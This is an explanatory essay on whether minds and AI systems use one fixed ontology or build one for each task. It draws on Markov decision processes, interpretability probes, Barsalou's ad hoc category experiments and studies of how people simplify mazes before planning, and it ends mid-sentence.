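# Task-specific ontologies and the idea of one fixed world model

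## What an ontology is, and what it means to build one for a task

Alignment researchers use the word "ontology" to mean the set of objects, categories and variables that a system, such as a person, a robot or a neural network, uses to represent the world and reason about it. A person whose ontology includes chairs groups many different objects together and treats them alike. Nobody has settled whether capable minds and machines keep one ontology for everything they do or make a new one for each task.

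A kitchen contains a stove, a refrigerator, a sink, a table, a rug, curtains, a window, a back door, a painting and a fire blanket. Someone cleaning the kitchen sorts these by the cleaning they need. The stove, sink and window need wiping, the rug and curtains need washing, and the painting is best left alone. An insurer wants to know what each thing would cost to replace and whether it belongs to the building or the contents. Someone escaping a fire needs to identify exits, obstacles and whatever is likely to burn next. The same window is therefore a dirty pane to the cleaner, part of the building to the insurer and a way out to the person escaping.

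GreaterWrong's *Ontology*, a reference page for the forum LessWrong, defines an ontology as a collection of sets of possible objects. Alice's "chairs" is one such set and Bob's is another, and the two can talk about chairs without trouble because their sets overlap almost entirely. The definition should also include variables, because someone cleaning the kitchen needs quantities, such as how greasy the stove is, and someone escaping from it needs relations, such as whether the table is between them and the door.

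The word "ontology" has two older uses. Philosophers use it to mean the study of what there is, and database engineers use it to mean a written catalogue of concepts, with definitions, that people and programs can share. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems*, a main reason for writing such a catalogue is to prevent concept drift, where a term changes meaning as programmers reuse it. Engineers nevertheless tailor their catalogues to a purpose. For example, software that warns of dangerous drug interactions may need little chemistry, and software for synthesising drugs may need no concept of a drug interaction.

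AI agents now write catalogues of this kind for themselves. In *AutoOntologyBench* (2026), nine models succeeded on an average of 38.7% of tasks when they could retrieve documents, and 44.8% when they could also use an ontology. The ontologies that the agents built were small, with a median of three concepts. These are written, task-specific ontologies. Whether the network that wrote one also uses its concepts internally is a separate question that is harder to answer.

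### World models and Markov decision processes

A world model is an internal model that predicts how the world will change, including in response to actions. Usage varies widely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) also counts learned representations of an environment's structure or current state. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) found no consensus on what such a model should predict, and argued that understanding the present situation should come before forecasting. The predictive sense is the easiest to make precise, because it has a standard mathematical setting, the Markov decision process.

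A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each next state, and a numerical reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (2018), gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. The robot has two states, battery high and battery low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (when the battery is low) recharge. It earns 1 point for each can and loses 3 points if its battery runs out, because someone then has to rescue it.

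| Battery now | Action | Battery next | Probability | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | search | high | α | cans found by searching |
| high | search | low | 1 − α | cans found by searching |
| low | search | low | β | cans found by searching |
| low | search | high, after a rescue | 1 − β | −3 |
| high | wait | high | 1 | cans brought |
| low | wait | low | 1 | cans brought |
| low | recharge | high | 1 | 0 |

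The probability column is the transition function, and a world model in the strict sense is an approximation of it. The states are the robot's ontology, which is very sparse and leaves out rooms, people and even cans. It is enough only if the state includes everything about the past that affects the future, which is the Markov property. If the battery also weakened with age, "high" would no longer determine the probabilities, and the designer would have to add a variable. Sutton and Barto note that states and actions differ greatly from task to task, and that choosing how to represent them is still more art than science.

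We can know that an agent has an excellent world model without knowing where its ontology came from. This matters for the best theoretical argument that capable agents share one model across tasks. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that anyone who can query an agent competent at enough multi-step goals can recover the transition function from its choices. The method is to offer the agent a choice between two goals. For example, the can robot could choose between a goal it meets if the battery drops in at most 30 of 100 searches and one it meets if the battery drops more often. Varying the threshold of 30 and finding where the robot's choice flips gives an estimate of the probability that the battery drops during a search. If the agent can handle goals of up to n successive steps, and its success rate falls short of the best possible by at most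 a fraction δ, the error in a recovered probability P is at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). For a fifty-fifty transition, a perfect agent and n = 51, the bound is 0.1. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or sometimes act at random.

This is evidence for something stable, since the same probabilities underlie the agent's choices on every goal. But Richens and colleagues take the set of states as given. Their theorem also shows only that the agent's behaviour encodes these probabilities, so an agent could still use one set of internal variables to choose its actions when cleaning and another when escaping.

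### Latent variables, and how to look for them

Many of the variables in an ontology are latent, meaning that the system infers or learns them to explain what it observes directly. For example, nobody sees the bias of a loaded die, but it accounts for the pattern of the rolls. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start from the fact that two agents can make identical predictions using quite different latent variables. They then work out when one agent can be sure that its latent variable is recoverable from the other's. That variable must meet two conditions, which they illustrate with the temperature of a gas. Once you know the temperature, distant chunks of the gas carry no further information about each other, and you can work out the temperature from any single chunk. Variables like this give some reason to expect different minds to converge, and Wentworth and Lorell point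 to practical signs that they do, such as infants learning a word from a handful of examples. But the guarantee requires both agents to make the same predictions about the same observations. A cleaner attending to grease and a person attending to smoke may not meet that requirement, even if they are the same person on different days.

To study what a neural network represents, researchers look at its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. A linear probe is a simple classifier that they train to detect a property from these activations. To find out whether a language model represents the back door as blocked, researchers would give it several hundred descriptions of kitchens, record the activations, label each description "blocked" or "clear", and fit one weight per activation so that the weighted sum separates the two labels. They would then test the probe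 on descriptions they hadn't used to fit it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) traces the method to work on grammar in language models and ranks it among the most widely used in the field.

A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) puts this caution as "Decodability is not causality", and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) repeats it. Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information. The researcher runs the model on a kitchen with a blocked door and saves some of the activations, then runs it on the same kitchen with the door clear and overwrites the corresponding activations with the saved ones. If the model now recommends the window, it is acting on something those activations carry.

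### Four possibilities

There are four ways in which one mind might manage all three jobs in the kitchen.

An agent might have one fixed ontology. It would then always represent a window as an object with a size, a price, a latch and some amount of dirt, and it would still represent the refrigerator's price while the curtains burned. Only its goal would change between tasks. *Asking without Telling* (2020) found something similar in the early language encoders BERT and ELMo, whose representations sorted words into "stable, consistent latent ontologies", including a category for persons. Those encoders had no goals, though, so the finding is weak evidence about what happens when goals differ.

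Another possibility is that each task selects what it needs from one fixed store. The store contains both the insurer's prices and the cleaner's grease, but neither is selected in an emergency. The things that are selected are represented in the same way as in any other task.

Rearrangement keeps the stored elements and changes the relations among them. The cleaner groups the window with the sink because both are hard surfaces to wipe. Someone facing a fire groups the window with the back door as ways out, and the sink with the fire blanket as ways to put the fire out.

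The last possibility is construction, in which the task leads the system to create a new variable. The person escaping may need to know how much time is left before smoke blocks the back door. Nobody needs that quantity for cleaning or insuring, and this person may never have thought about it before. They have to derive it from things they already know, such as where the fire is and how fast it spreads, but every new variable is derived from something. A variable counts as constructed if the system did not hold it beforehand and now reasons with it.

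Real systems may well do several of these at once, and the borders need some care.

One can tell a fixed ontology from selection by testing for something the task does not need. One could ask the person, once safely out on the lawn, what was in the painting. With a network, one could train a probe for the refrigerator's price on activations from the escape task. If the probe does as well there as in the insurance task, the ontology looks fixed; if it does no better than chance, the network has left the price out. The probe has to be newly trained, since one carried over from the insurance task might fail merely because the price is now represented in a different place. In an intermediate case, the price is readable but patching it changes nothing. Someone who only wants to read the concept can treat this as a fixed ontology, but for someone predicting behaviour it is closer to selection.

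We can distinguish selection from rearrangement by looking at the relations among things that both tasks use. A change in similarity alone does not show rearrangement, since an insurer who stops considering price will find a cheap rug and an expensive one more alike simply because a variable was dropped. Selection can make two objects more alike by dropping the variables on which they differ, but it cannot distinguish two objects that agree on every stored variable. If two objects have identical stored descriptions and the task makes them different, selection cannot be the whole explanation.

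Construction is the hardest to establish. Probing for the time left and finding it during the escape, but not during cleaning, doesn't distinguish construction from selection, because a probe would also miss a stored variable that hadn't been selected. A better test uses a variable so odd that no earlier experience could have put it in the store, such as the number of blue objects between the stove and the nearest exit. The experimenter then uses patching to check that the system computes this number as one internal quantity and acts on it. The probe must also be weak, because a stronger one may compute the variable itself from other information in the network, even if the network doesn't. Linear probes are popular partly for that reason, though even they will "find" any variable that is a weighted sum of others in the network.

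### Why a mind cannot store every grouping

Storing every possible grouping in advance, instead of constructing groupings for each task, quickly becomes impractical as the number of objects grows. Each of the ten things in the kitchen is either in a given set or out of it, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets. But the cleaner wants to sort all ten into groups that do not overlap, and there are more ways to do that. Three objects can be grouped in five ways: all together, all separate, or any one apart from the other two. Four objects can be grouped in 15 ways and ten in 115,975, according to NIST's *Set Partitions*. For twenty objects, OEIS's *Bell or exponential numbers* gives 51,724,158,235,372.

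Seventeen yes-or-no choices are enough to pick out any one of the 115,975 groupings, so making one when it is needed takes little work, even though storing them all takes a lot of space. That does not prove that anyone makes groupings this way. A fixed ontology with a variable for flammability yields the group "things that burn" without listing it, and most of the 115,975 groupings are useless.

Even a mind that stored all 1,024 sets of the ten objects would have to count some sets more than others. Any two objects appear together in exactly 256 of the sets, so if every set counted equally, the stove would be no more like the refrigerator than like the curtains. The essay *What's a good ontology?* (2015) argues that a concept's quality can be checked against the facts, but only relative to a goal. If that is right, every mind has to choose which sets count more, and the four possibilities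 differ in how much of that choosing the mind does once and how much it repeats for each task.

This matters for alignment because people want to read concepts inside AI systems and to specify goals in terms of them. Suppose engineers train a probe to detect whether a household robot represents a person in the room, using data from when the robot is cleaning. If the robot keeps the same concept of a person, the probe will still work in a fire. If the robot selects or rearranges concepts for each task, the probe may stop detecting people or pick up something else. If it constructs new concepts, its behaviour may depend on a variable that nobody has a probe for. Changes in ontology also cause problems for goals. *what is ontology*, a LessWrong post, discusses a machine that values diamonds, learns nuclear physics, and then has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. A system with a fixed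 ontology would face that kind of question only when it learned something new about the world, whereas one that builds its ontology for the task could face it every time the task changed. Ontology identification, the search for the parts of a system's ontology that correspond to given human concepts, is much easier if an answer found in one task holds in the next.

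## Ad hoc categories in people

Psychologists trace the idea that people make categories to suit a task to experiments by Lawrence Barsalou. In *Ad hoc categories*, Barsalou (1983) gave that name to categories people put together to serve a goal, such as "things to sell at a garage sale" and "things to take from one's home during a fire". By definition, these categories cut across the way properties go together in the world, and most people rarely think of them.

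Someone who knows the category "bird" can infer from an animal's feathers that it probably flies, builds nests and has no gills. Barsalou's examples of things to take from a burning house, which are children, a dog, a stereo and a blanket, share no such cluster of properties. The dog has more in common with the mice under the floor, which nobody would rescue, than with the stereo. Barsalou calls categories like "bird" and "furniture" "common categories". Wentworth and Lorell's idea of natural latents would lead us to expect different minds to share categories of this kind.

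### Barsalou's model

Some members of a common category are better examples of it than others. A chair is a more typical piece of furniture than a bookcase, and people are unsure whether a radio is furniture. Barsalou wanted to know whether ad hoc categories also have this gradient or are lists whose members are all equally good examples. His prediction came from a model that combines a network of associations in memory with a process that compares concepts.

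In the network, concepts and properties are nodes, and the link between two nodes grows stronger the more often and the more recently someone has thought of them together. Strong links connect "furniture" and "chair" in both directions, and also connect the properties that make up the concept of furniture. For an ad hoc category, all these links are weak or missing, because hardly anyone has thought of the category before. Only some of a concept's properties come to mind at any one time. "Basketball" may always bring up "round", but it brings up "floats" only when there is water nearby.

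The comparison process takes two concepts that are active in the network and works out how similar they are. Barsalou assumed that it works roughly as in Amos Tversky's contrast model. If A and B are the properties of the two concepts, then

similarity = θ·f(A and B) − α·f(A only) − β·f(B only)

where f measures how much a set of properties matters and θ, α and β are weights. Shared properties raise the similarity and unshared ones lower it. A member of a category is typical to the extent that it is similar to the category's concept.

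This comparison doesn't depend on how long the person has had the concept, so the model predicts that a category someone just made up will have as clear a typicality gradient as "fruit". It also predicts that people will have more trouble listing the members of an ad hoc category, remembering it, and noticing that a set of things belongs to it.

### Judging and listing members

In Experiment 1, twelve undergraduates read short stories about people with goals. In one, Martin has moved to the West Coast and cannot make friends. The students then saw the name of a category ("ways to make friends") and six items, circled the items that belonged, and ranked all six from best example to worst. Across eight such categories, the average agreement between two students' rankings was 0.87, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings.

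Some of that agreement came from easy comparisons. The ways to make friends included "join a card playing club" and "get convicted for murder", which can be ranked without a fine sense of typicality. Agreement was lower among the clear members alone (0.54) and the clear non-members alone (0.37), but these figures are better evidence that the gradient is real. Barsalou also included eight borderline items, such as moving to a remote part of Wyoming to escape the Mafia, and the students disagreed about whether five of them belonged.

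Experiment 2 added common categories for comparison. Twenty students wrote down the first four examples that came to mind for nine common categories, such as birds and tools, and nine ad hoc ones, such as "plunder taken by conquerors" and "things that can float". The 80 answers for each category contained an average of 20.33 different examples for common categories and 37.00 for ad hoc ones. The most popular example came from 84% of the students for a common category and 56% for an ad hoc one.

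Another 24 students judged how typical six of these examples were, half by rating them and half by ranking them. Agreement on the ratings was 0.56 for ad hoc categories and 0.50 for common ones. On the rankings it was 0.54 and 0.57. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the students agreed about as well on ad hoc categories, such as plunder, as on common ones, such as vegetables. Nine categories of each kind are too few to rule out a small difference, but the agreement does show that ad hoc categories have an internal order.

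Twelve more students then had 15 seconds per category to write down as many examples as they could. They averaged 5.67 for the common categories and 4.22 for the ad hoc ones. Barsalou attributed this difference to weak links between an ad hoc category and its members, but also considered a more mundane explanation, category size. Far more things have a smell than are fruit, and answers would vary more across a larger category even if people knew it just as well.

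Barsalou had two replies. If size were the only cause, the number of examples should fall steadily as the number of students naming them rises. But common categories had an average of 0.77 examples named by 11 to 15 of the 20 students, and 1.21 named by 16 to 20. No ad hoc category had an example named by that many. The correlation between an example's typicality ranking and how often students produced it was also higher for common categories (0.90) than for ad hoc ones (0.65). Both results suggest that common categories have familiar examples that people tend to name. Size may still have played some part, and Barsalou does not deny it.

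### Remembering and recognising a category

In Experiment 3, Barsalou avoided the problem by giving people the category members. Thirty-six undergraduates, in three groups of twelve, each studied 48 words in clusters of four. One group saw clusters from common categories ("vegetables": potato, corn, celery, spinach), another saw clusters from ad hoc categories ("manufactured by humans": telephone, helicopter, camera, refrigerator), and the third saw clusters of unrelated words. Barsalou matched the lists for word frequency and how easy the words were to picture. The two category groups saw a label before each cluster. After a three-minute distraction, everyone had five minutes to recall the words, and the two category groups then tried again with the labels in front of them.

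| Average per student | Unrelated | Ad hoc | Common | Ad hoc, with labels | Common, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 48 words recalled | 33% | 42% | 58% | 59% | 73% |
| Clusters with at least one word recalled (of 12) | 7.33 | 7.33 | 9.42 | 10.75 | 11.75 |
| Words recalled from each of those clusters (of 4) | 2.15 | 2.72 | 2.94 | 2.59 | 2.96 |
| Words recalled that were not on the list | 1.08 | 0.92 | 2.42 | 1.44 | 3.50 |

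Strikingly, students who had just read twelve ad hoc labels recalled words from no more clusters than students who had seen no labels (second row). But once they reached a cluster, they recalled more of it than the students with unrelated words. An ad hoc category apparently helps people recall its members together but is itself hard to recall. The common-category group also made the most false recalls, as one would expect if "fruit" brings its usual members to mind whether or not they were on the list. However, none of these students needed the categories for anything, and people may well remember a category better when they need it.

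Experiment 4 tested the reverse direction, from members to category, by asking twenty-four students to try to name what the four items in each set had in common. Eight sets came from ad hoc categories, three came from common categories and three were unrelated words. One ad hoc set consisted of moving to the remote reaches of Wyoming, sailing around the world, going to Mexico and becoming a drunk in Detroit. Half the students first read a story to go with each set. For this set, the story was about Roy, who has double-crossed the Mafia and will be dead in a week if he stays in Las Vegas.

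The students rated how easily they had found a label, from 1 to 7. For ad hoc sets, the average was 4.29 without a story and 6.33 with one. For common sets, it was 6.94 without a story and 6.83 with one. Six judges then sorted the students' labels by meaning. Twelve students' labels for an ad hoc set fell into nearly six different categories without a story and just over two with one.

Roy's story nearly gives the answer away, so the size of the improvement is not very surprising. Students needed no story to label the common categories, which matters more. Stories even seemed to make labels for common sets a little more varied, because students wrote things like "John's favorite fruit" instead of "fruit", though this difference was only marginally significant. Students without a story still came up with a label 31% of the time for unrelated words such as "blue", "erase", "riddle" and "monkey".

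Barsalou points out that it would be a nuisance if every chair brought to mind "emergency firewood" and "used to prop doors open". Any object belongs to a vast number of possible categories, and people are better off if only the useful ones come to mind.

### How a new category gets its members

Barsalou suggests that when people have no stored links from a category to its members, they generate candidates from a category they know well and test each one. To find restaurants for watching a sunset, a person might go through the local Indian restaurants, then the seafood restaurants, checking each for large windows, a western exposure and a clear view. People can form the concept they test against by adding properties to an old concept ("desk with a large surface"), removing them ("salad without dressing"), or starting from a bare property ("things that are flammable").

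The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on ad hoc categories describes a later version of this account, in which a person starts with a plan that has slots to fill. For example, someone in Glasgow planning a holiday has a slot for the destination. They add a constraint that it must be reachable by train and a preference for few stops, which narrows the options to Inverness, London, Brussels and Paris. They fill separate slots for places to stay and things to pack in the same way.

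A category stops being ad hoc with practice. After reading a list of items from common categories, such as birds and fruits, people can say roughly how many of each they saw, even if they did not expect the question. Barsalou reports that he and Brian Ross found that people could not do this for ad hoc categories at first, but did as well as with common ones after working with the categories repeatedly for a week. For this reason, Barsalou later used the broader term "goal-derived categories", which covers both new and familiar ones. The encyclopedia entry includes "food" among them, since it covers apples, salmon and bread but excludes most plants and animals.

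This makes it harder to tell from behaviour whether someone has selected a category or constructed it. An experienced camper may write from memory the same packing list that a first-time camper works out.

### Ideals and the diet example

A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin because it has more in common with other birds. Psychologists call a member's average similarity to the rest of its category "family resemblance". In 1985 Barsalou reported that closeness to an ideal, not family resemblance, predicts typicality in goal-derived categories. An ideal is a feature that a member should have to serve the goal as well as possible.

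The ideal for "foods to eat on a diet" is zero calories. Suppose the category has five members with roughly the calories shown below. They average 89 calories per 100 grams.

| Food | Calories per 100 g | Rank by closeness to zero | Rank by closeness to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cucumber | 15 | 1 | 4 |
| Apple | 50 | 2 | 2 |
| Low-fat yogurt | 60 | 3 | 1 |
| Boiled egg | 155 | 4 | 3 |
| Chicken breast | 165 | 5 | 5 |

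If typicality followed the average, yogurt would be the best example of a diet food and cucumber nearly the worst, but cucumber comes first if typicality follows the ideal. Family resemblance takes in every property, including those irrelevant to dieting, such as the white color that eggs and yogurt share. In the contrast model, the concept of a diet food contains only the properties that matter for dieting, and all others get a weight of zero.

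The ideal of zero calories comes from the dieter's goal. It could not come from averaging over examples, because none of the five foods has zero calories. But a dieter may already know roughly how fattening each food is, and then only has to attend to that and ignore the rest. A hiker packing for a long walk could use the same knowledge to rank the five foods in the opposite order. Both are selecting from a fixed store of properties, even though the resulting group of foods may be one they have never thought of before.

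Ideals also turn up in categories that are not ad hoc. According to the encyclopedia entry, people judge vegetables partly by how nutritious they are and partly by family resemblance. In their review *Typicality*, Dieciuc and Folstein (2018) describe a comparison of Menominee Native American and European American fishing experts from Wisconsin. The Menominee rated sturgeon and trout as the most typical fish, while the European Americans chose gamefish. Both groups' ratings followed what the experts valued rather than what the average fish was like. These experts had known their fish for years, so the use of an ideal doesn't show that someone made the category on the spot.

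### Are all concepts ad hoc?

Barsalou's 1983 paper treats common categories as stored in memory and ad hoc ones as made when needed. In 2015 Daniel Casasanto and Gary Lupyan argued that people make all of their concepts when they need them, including "bird" and "chair". Athanasopoulos, Flecken and Vanek (2026), in *Ad hoc concepts and linguistic relativity*, defend the same view. On their account, people use a different concept of a bird when thinking about pets than when thinking about flight or dietary rules, and no fixed concept underlies these uses.

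The encyclopedia entry objects that this conflates two things. "Bird" may vary from one occasion to the next, but it still reflects which properties occur together in the world, whereas "things to take from a burning house" does not. Barsalou himself wrote about the first kind of variation in 1987 without calling it ad hoc.

Others had defended stored concepts before Casasanto and Lupyan wrote. In a summary of the 2009 book *Doing without Concepts*, Machery characterised a concept as a body of information in long-term memory that people use by default in most higher thinking. But Machery also argues in the book that psychologists should drop the notion of a concept altogether, which makes the work hard to use in defence of one fixed concept of a bird. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on concepts favours keeping the notion, but also holds that people draw on different stored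 information in different contexts. Marco Mazzone and Elisabetta Lalumera, in *Concepts* (2010), considered stored versus created a false choice. They argued that nobody had shown that concepts lack a stable, general core, which attracts other information to suit the occasion.

The numbers on agreement partly support both sides. Dieciuc and Folstein report a study by Wenchi Yeh and Barsalou in which people judged typicality twice, two weeks apart. When the question gave no context, different people's judgments correlated at only 0.45, but a person's own two sets of judgments correlated at 0.81. When the question specified a context, the figures rose to 0.70 and 0.88. People also listed the properties of various categories, and after two weeks only 67% of a person's list was the same.

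Defenders of stored concepts can cite the 0.81, and defenders of ad hoc concepts can cite the 33% of properties that changed. The effect of context also fits both views. If people given no context each imagine their own, then supplying one should make them agree more, whether they use it to build a concept or to select part of a stored one.

Some experiments are harder to reconcile with a core that determines typicality in every context. Emilie Roth and Edward Shoben asked people about beverages in a scene with a truck driver eating a doughnut at a truck stop. Coffee was the most typical drink there, and milk was more typical than tea, although tea is more like coffee. However, Dieciuc and Folstein cite studies in which asking people to take a different point of view did not change their typicality judgments.

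The strongest evidence for lasting structure comes from semantic dementia, a disease in which people gradually lose their knowledge of what things are as the front of the temporal lobes wastes away. Patients draw a camel without its hump and a duck with four legs. They may deny that a penguin is a bird and say that a butterfly is one. Knowledge of what is typical outlasts knowledge of what is distinctive in drawing, naming and sorting. This shared pattern would be odd if people built a concept from scratch for each task. When Anna Woollams temporarily disrupted the same region in healthy volunteers with magnetic pulses, they too became slower to name atypical things than typical ones.

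Casasanto and Lupyan can accept that people store something. Athanasopoulos and colleagues describe a concept as the product of a person's history and their present situation, and the history must leave traces in memory. They discuss experiments by Casasanto and colleagues on how people judge time. English speakers, who talk of a "long" night, tend to think that more time has passed when a line on a screen grows longer. Greek speakers, who talk of a "big" night, make the corresponding mistake about a container filling up. English speakers who practised the Greek way of talking began to make the Greek mistake. Steven Pinker has dismissed such effects as people leaning one way or another in a vague task while their minds keep the same structure. Athanasopoulos and colleagues reply that this assumes a fixed structure. That is fair, but the difference between Greek and English speakers persisted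 even when a second task kept them from using words silently, which suggests that something lasting causes it.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to call a concept. Hernández-Conde (2017), in *Life Cycle of a Concept in the Ad Hoc Cognition Framework*, answers Casasanto and Lupyan by distinguishing the concept in storage from the concept in use, two notions that belong to different stages of a concept's life. Dieciuc and Folstein similarly divide typicality into a stable structure in long-term memory and a flexible use of it in working memory. Such a division fits the evidence better than either extreme. One factual question remains about whether any property of a concept comes to mind on every occasion. Barsalou's 1983 model allowed for such properties, like the roundness of a basketball, but by 2015 he had co-authored a paper stating that "concepts have no cores at all".

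The experiments bear on the choice between one ontology and many by showing that people can group familiar things in ways they have not stored, and that the new groups have a typicality gradient immediately. They do not show that people construct new variables, because the students worked with ordinary objects and activities and with properties they already knew, such as floating or being poisonous. They could have done everything by selecting and recombining stored properties. The 1983 model also does not explain how people select the right properties for a goal. Barsalou thought this was perhaps one of the most difficult problems about ad hoc categories and expected a theory of problem solving to answer it. Later work on construals, the simplified versions of a task that people use for planning, offers part of such a theory.

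## How people simplify a maze before planning a route

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022) offered a testable account of how people pick out what matters when planning a route in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*. They propose that people choose a construal, or simplified mental representation, that leads to a good plan while containing as little as possible. They mention ad hoc categories as a sign that people can tailor what they represent to a goal, and aim to predict from general principles what someone will leave out.

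Earlier theories of planning mostly assumed a fixed representation. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described a chess player who has the whole board in mind and saves effort by considering only promising moves. Ho and colleagues point out that the player can also save effort by ignoring some pieces.

### Two loops

In their experiments, a person uses the arrow keys to move a dot through a maze on a grid. This is a Markov decision process, like the can-collecting robot's, in which every step costs 1 until the dot reaches the goal. A construal simplifies the transition function, which Ho and colleagues break up into separate cause-effect relations. One relation covers movement (pressing the right arrow moves the dot right), and each obstacle has its own (the dot cannot enter these squares). A relation φᵢ assigns a number to each possible next state s′ after action a in state s. A construal c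 is a set of these relations, and the person plans with their product:

P_c(s′ | s, a) ∝ ∏ φᵢ(s′ | s, a), taken over the relations in c

The sign ∝ means that the products are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose someone presses the right arrow when an obstacle is immediately to the right of the dot. The movement relation gives 0.99999 to moving and 0.00001 to staying put. If the obstacle's relation gives 0 to moving and 1 to staying, the products are 0 and 0.00001, which rescale to 0 and 1, so the person expects the dot to stay put. If they had left the obstacle out of their construal, they would have expected the dot to move.

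An inner loop finds the best plan for a given construal. An outer loop compares construals by how well their plans would do in the real maze, and charges 1 for each obstacle included. Ho and colleagues call the result the value of representation:

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

Here π_c is the plan made with construal c, U(π_c) is the utility of following that plan in the real maze, and |c| is the number of obstacles in the construal.

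For example, suppose the goal is five squares up and five to the right, and there are seven obstacles. One is a wall along the right-hand side of the first five squares on the way up, and the other six are out of the way. The shortest route is straight up and then right, which takes 10 steps. Someone who ignores all the obstacles will think at first that up and right are equally good, and the model has them choose between equally good moves at random. Pressing the right arrow next to the wall fails, so they waste an average of one press at each of the five squares, which brings their average to 15 steps.

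| What the person notices | Average steps | Obstacles in construal | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 0 | −15 |
| The wall | 10 | 1 | −11 |
| One of the other six | 15 | 1 | −16 |
| The wall and one other | 10 | 2 | −12 |
| All seven | 10 | 7 | −17 |

Noticing everything scores worse than noticing nothing, but this depends on the assumption that keeping one obstacle in mind lowers the score as much as taking one step. If it lowered the score by a tenth as much, noticing all seven obstacles would score −10.7, compared with −15 for noticing none. Noticing only the wall is best in both cases, and would stop being best only if keeping an obstacle in mind lowered the score more than taking five steps.

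Ignoring an obstacle can do far more damage than this. If the goal were directly behind the obstacle, someone who ignored it would see only one best move and keep pressing the same key forever. Ho and colleagues weight each step at 0.99 of the one before, which caps the total penalty for being stuck at 100.

Seven obstacles allow 2⁷ = 128 construals. Ho and colleagues calculated the value of each one and assumed that people choose a construal with probability proportional to exp(VOR/0.1). A construal worth one point more is then about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen, so in the example nearly everyone should notice the wall and nothing else. They predicted how aware people will be of an obstacle by adding up the probabilities of all the construals that contain it.

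### The maze experiments

In the first experiment, 161 people each solved twelve mazes. Every maze had the same cross-shaped wall in the middle and seven obstacles that varied from maze to maze. After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle on an eight-point scale, which Ho and colleagues rescaled to 0 to 1. Awareness was 0.133 higher for each standard deviation increase in the model's prediction for an obstacle. Ho and colleagues also divided the 84 obstacles into high and low, once by the model's predictions and once by people's ratings. The two divisions matched with an effect size of w = 0.52, which statisticians conventionally call large.

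The participants could have been reporting what they noticed while moving, so in a second experiment, with 162 people, the obstacles vanished at the first step and people had to plan beforehand. The effect was 0.115, and it was 0.106 when the questions came after only two steps.

A more serious difficulty is that useful obstacles tend to be near the route. Ho and colleagues compared their model with ten rival predictors, including various distances and two methods of searching through possible moves. The search methods matter because someone who tries out moves in their head will notice the obstacles they run into without choosing a construal. Ho and colleagues used AIC, a score that measures how well a statistical model fits and penalises extra predictors. For the first experiment, removing value-guided construal from a combined model worsened the score by 499, compared with 1,080 for removing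 the distance-from-path predictor.

To separate the two, they designed four "critical mazes" in which some obstacles matter a lot but are far from the best path. In a post of the same title for Springer Nature Communities, Ho explains how this can happen. Suppose the best route goes through the upper left of a maze, and an obstacle blocks a route through the lower right. Without that obstacle, the lower right might be the better route. A planner therefore has reason to notice it, even though the dot never goes near it.

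Of the 156 people who solved these mazes, half rated their awareness of the obstacles and half took a recall test. In the test, people saw an obstacle in its original place and a copy somewhere else, and chose which had been in the maze. When value-guided construal's prediction for an obstacle was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a correct answer nearly doubled (a coefficient of 0.648) and confidence was 0.104 higher. In the other group, awareness was 0.175 higher. This time, removing value-guided construal from the combined model worsened the AIC for recall accuracy by 112, while removing distance from the path worsened it by only 6. In every experiment, value-guided construal was the most or second most important predictor.

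People might remember an obstacle only because they looked at it or moved past it. Ho and colleagues gave the same recall test to two groups who had not planned anything. One group of 88 people saw the same patterns for as long as the original participants had studied them, but only had to watch for a red dot. The other group, of 80, collected "breadcrumbs" along the path an original participant had taken. When the analysis accounted for both groups' answers, the model's coefficient for recall accuracy fell only slightly, to 0.58. The coefficients for confidence and awareness fell much further, to 0.039 and 0.054. Looking and moving seem to explain much of how aware people feel of an obstacle, but little of whether they remember where it was.

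The last two experiments, with 167 and 179 people, hid each obstacle until the participant moved the mouse over it. When the prediction for an obstacle was one standard deviation higher, the odds that someone would uncover it were roughly twice as high.

Together, these results make a strong case that people leave out parts of a maze that don't matter to their plan. The evidence that they do so optimally is weaker. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues reanalysed two of the datasets and collected a third. They found that attention spills over, so that people who were aware of an obstacle also tended to be aware of its neighbours, relevant or not. A version of the model that averages the prediction for each obstacle with those for obstacles within three squares fitted all three datasets better than the original. In the new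 dataset, however, the improvement appeared only in mazes whose relevant obstacles were not concentrated on one side. The researchers also found, to their surprise, that people solved mazes faster when their awareness departed further from the original model's predictions. One would expect the opposite if the model's construals were the best ones for people. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues suggest that other features of a maze affect both awareness and speed.

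All of this is selection in the sense used earlier. The obstacles were already drawn as separate blue shapes, and each construal was a subset of them. Construals also keep the original states, actions and utilities, so a person who ignores six obstacles still represents the dot's position on the same grid. Participants did not have to group the squares in a new way, as in state abstraction, or invent a variable.

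### Building a construal during planning

The outer loop tests 128 plans against the real maze, with all seven obstacles in it, to establish that only the wall matters. Planning once with all seven would be less work. Ho and colleagues used the loop to derive predictions and did not propose that people carry it out. They left open how people find good construals.

Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, suggest that people build the construal while they plan. Their simulated planner starts with a construal containing only the dot, the goal and the central cross. It plans a route and simulates following it, checking the real maze before each step. If an obstacle blocks the next square, the planner adds it to the construal and plans again from its current square. It also gradually drops from the construal obstacles it has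 not needed for a while.

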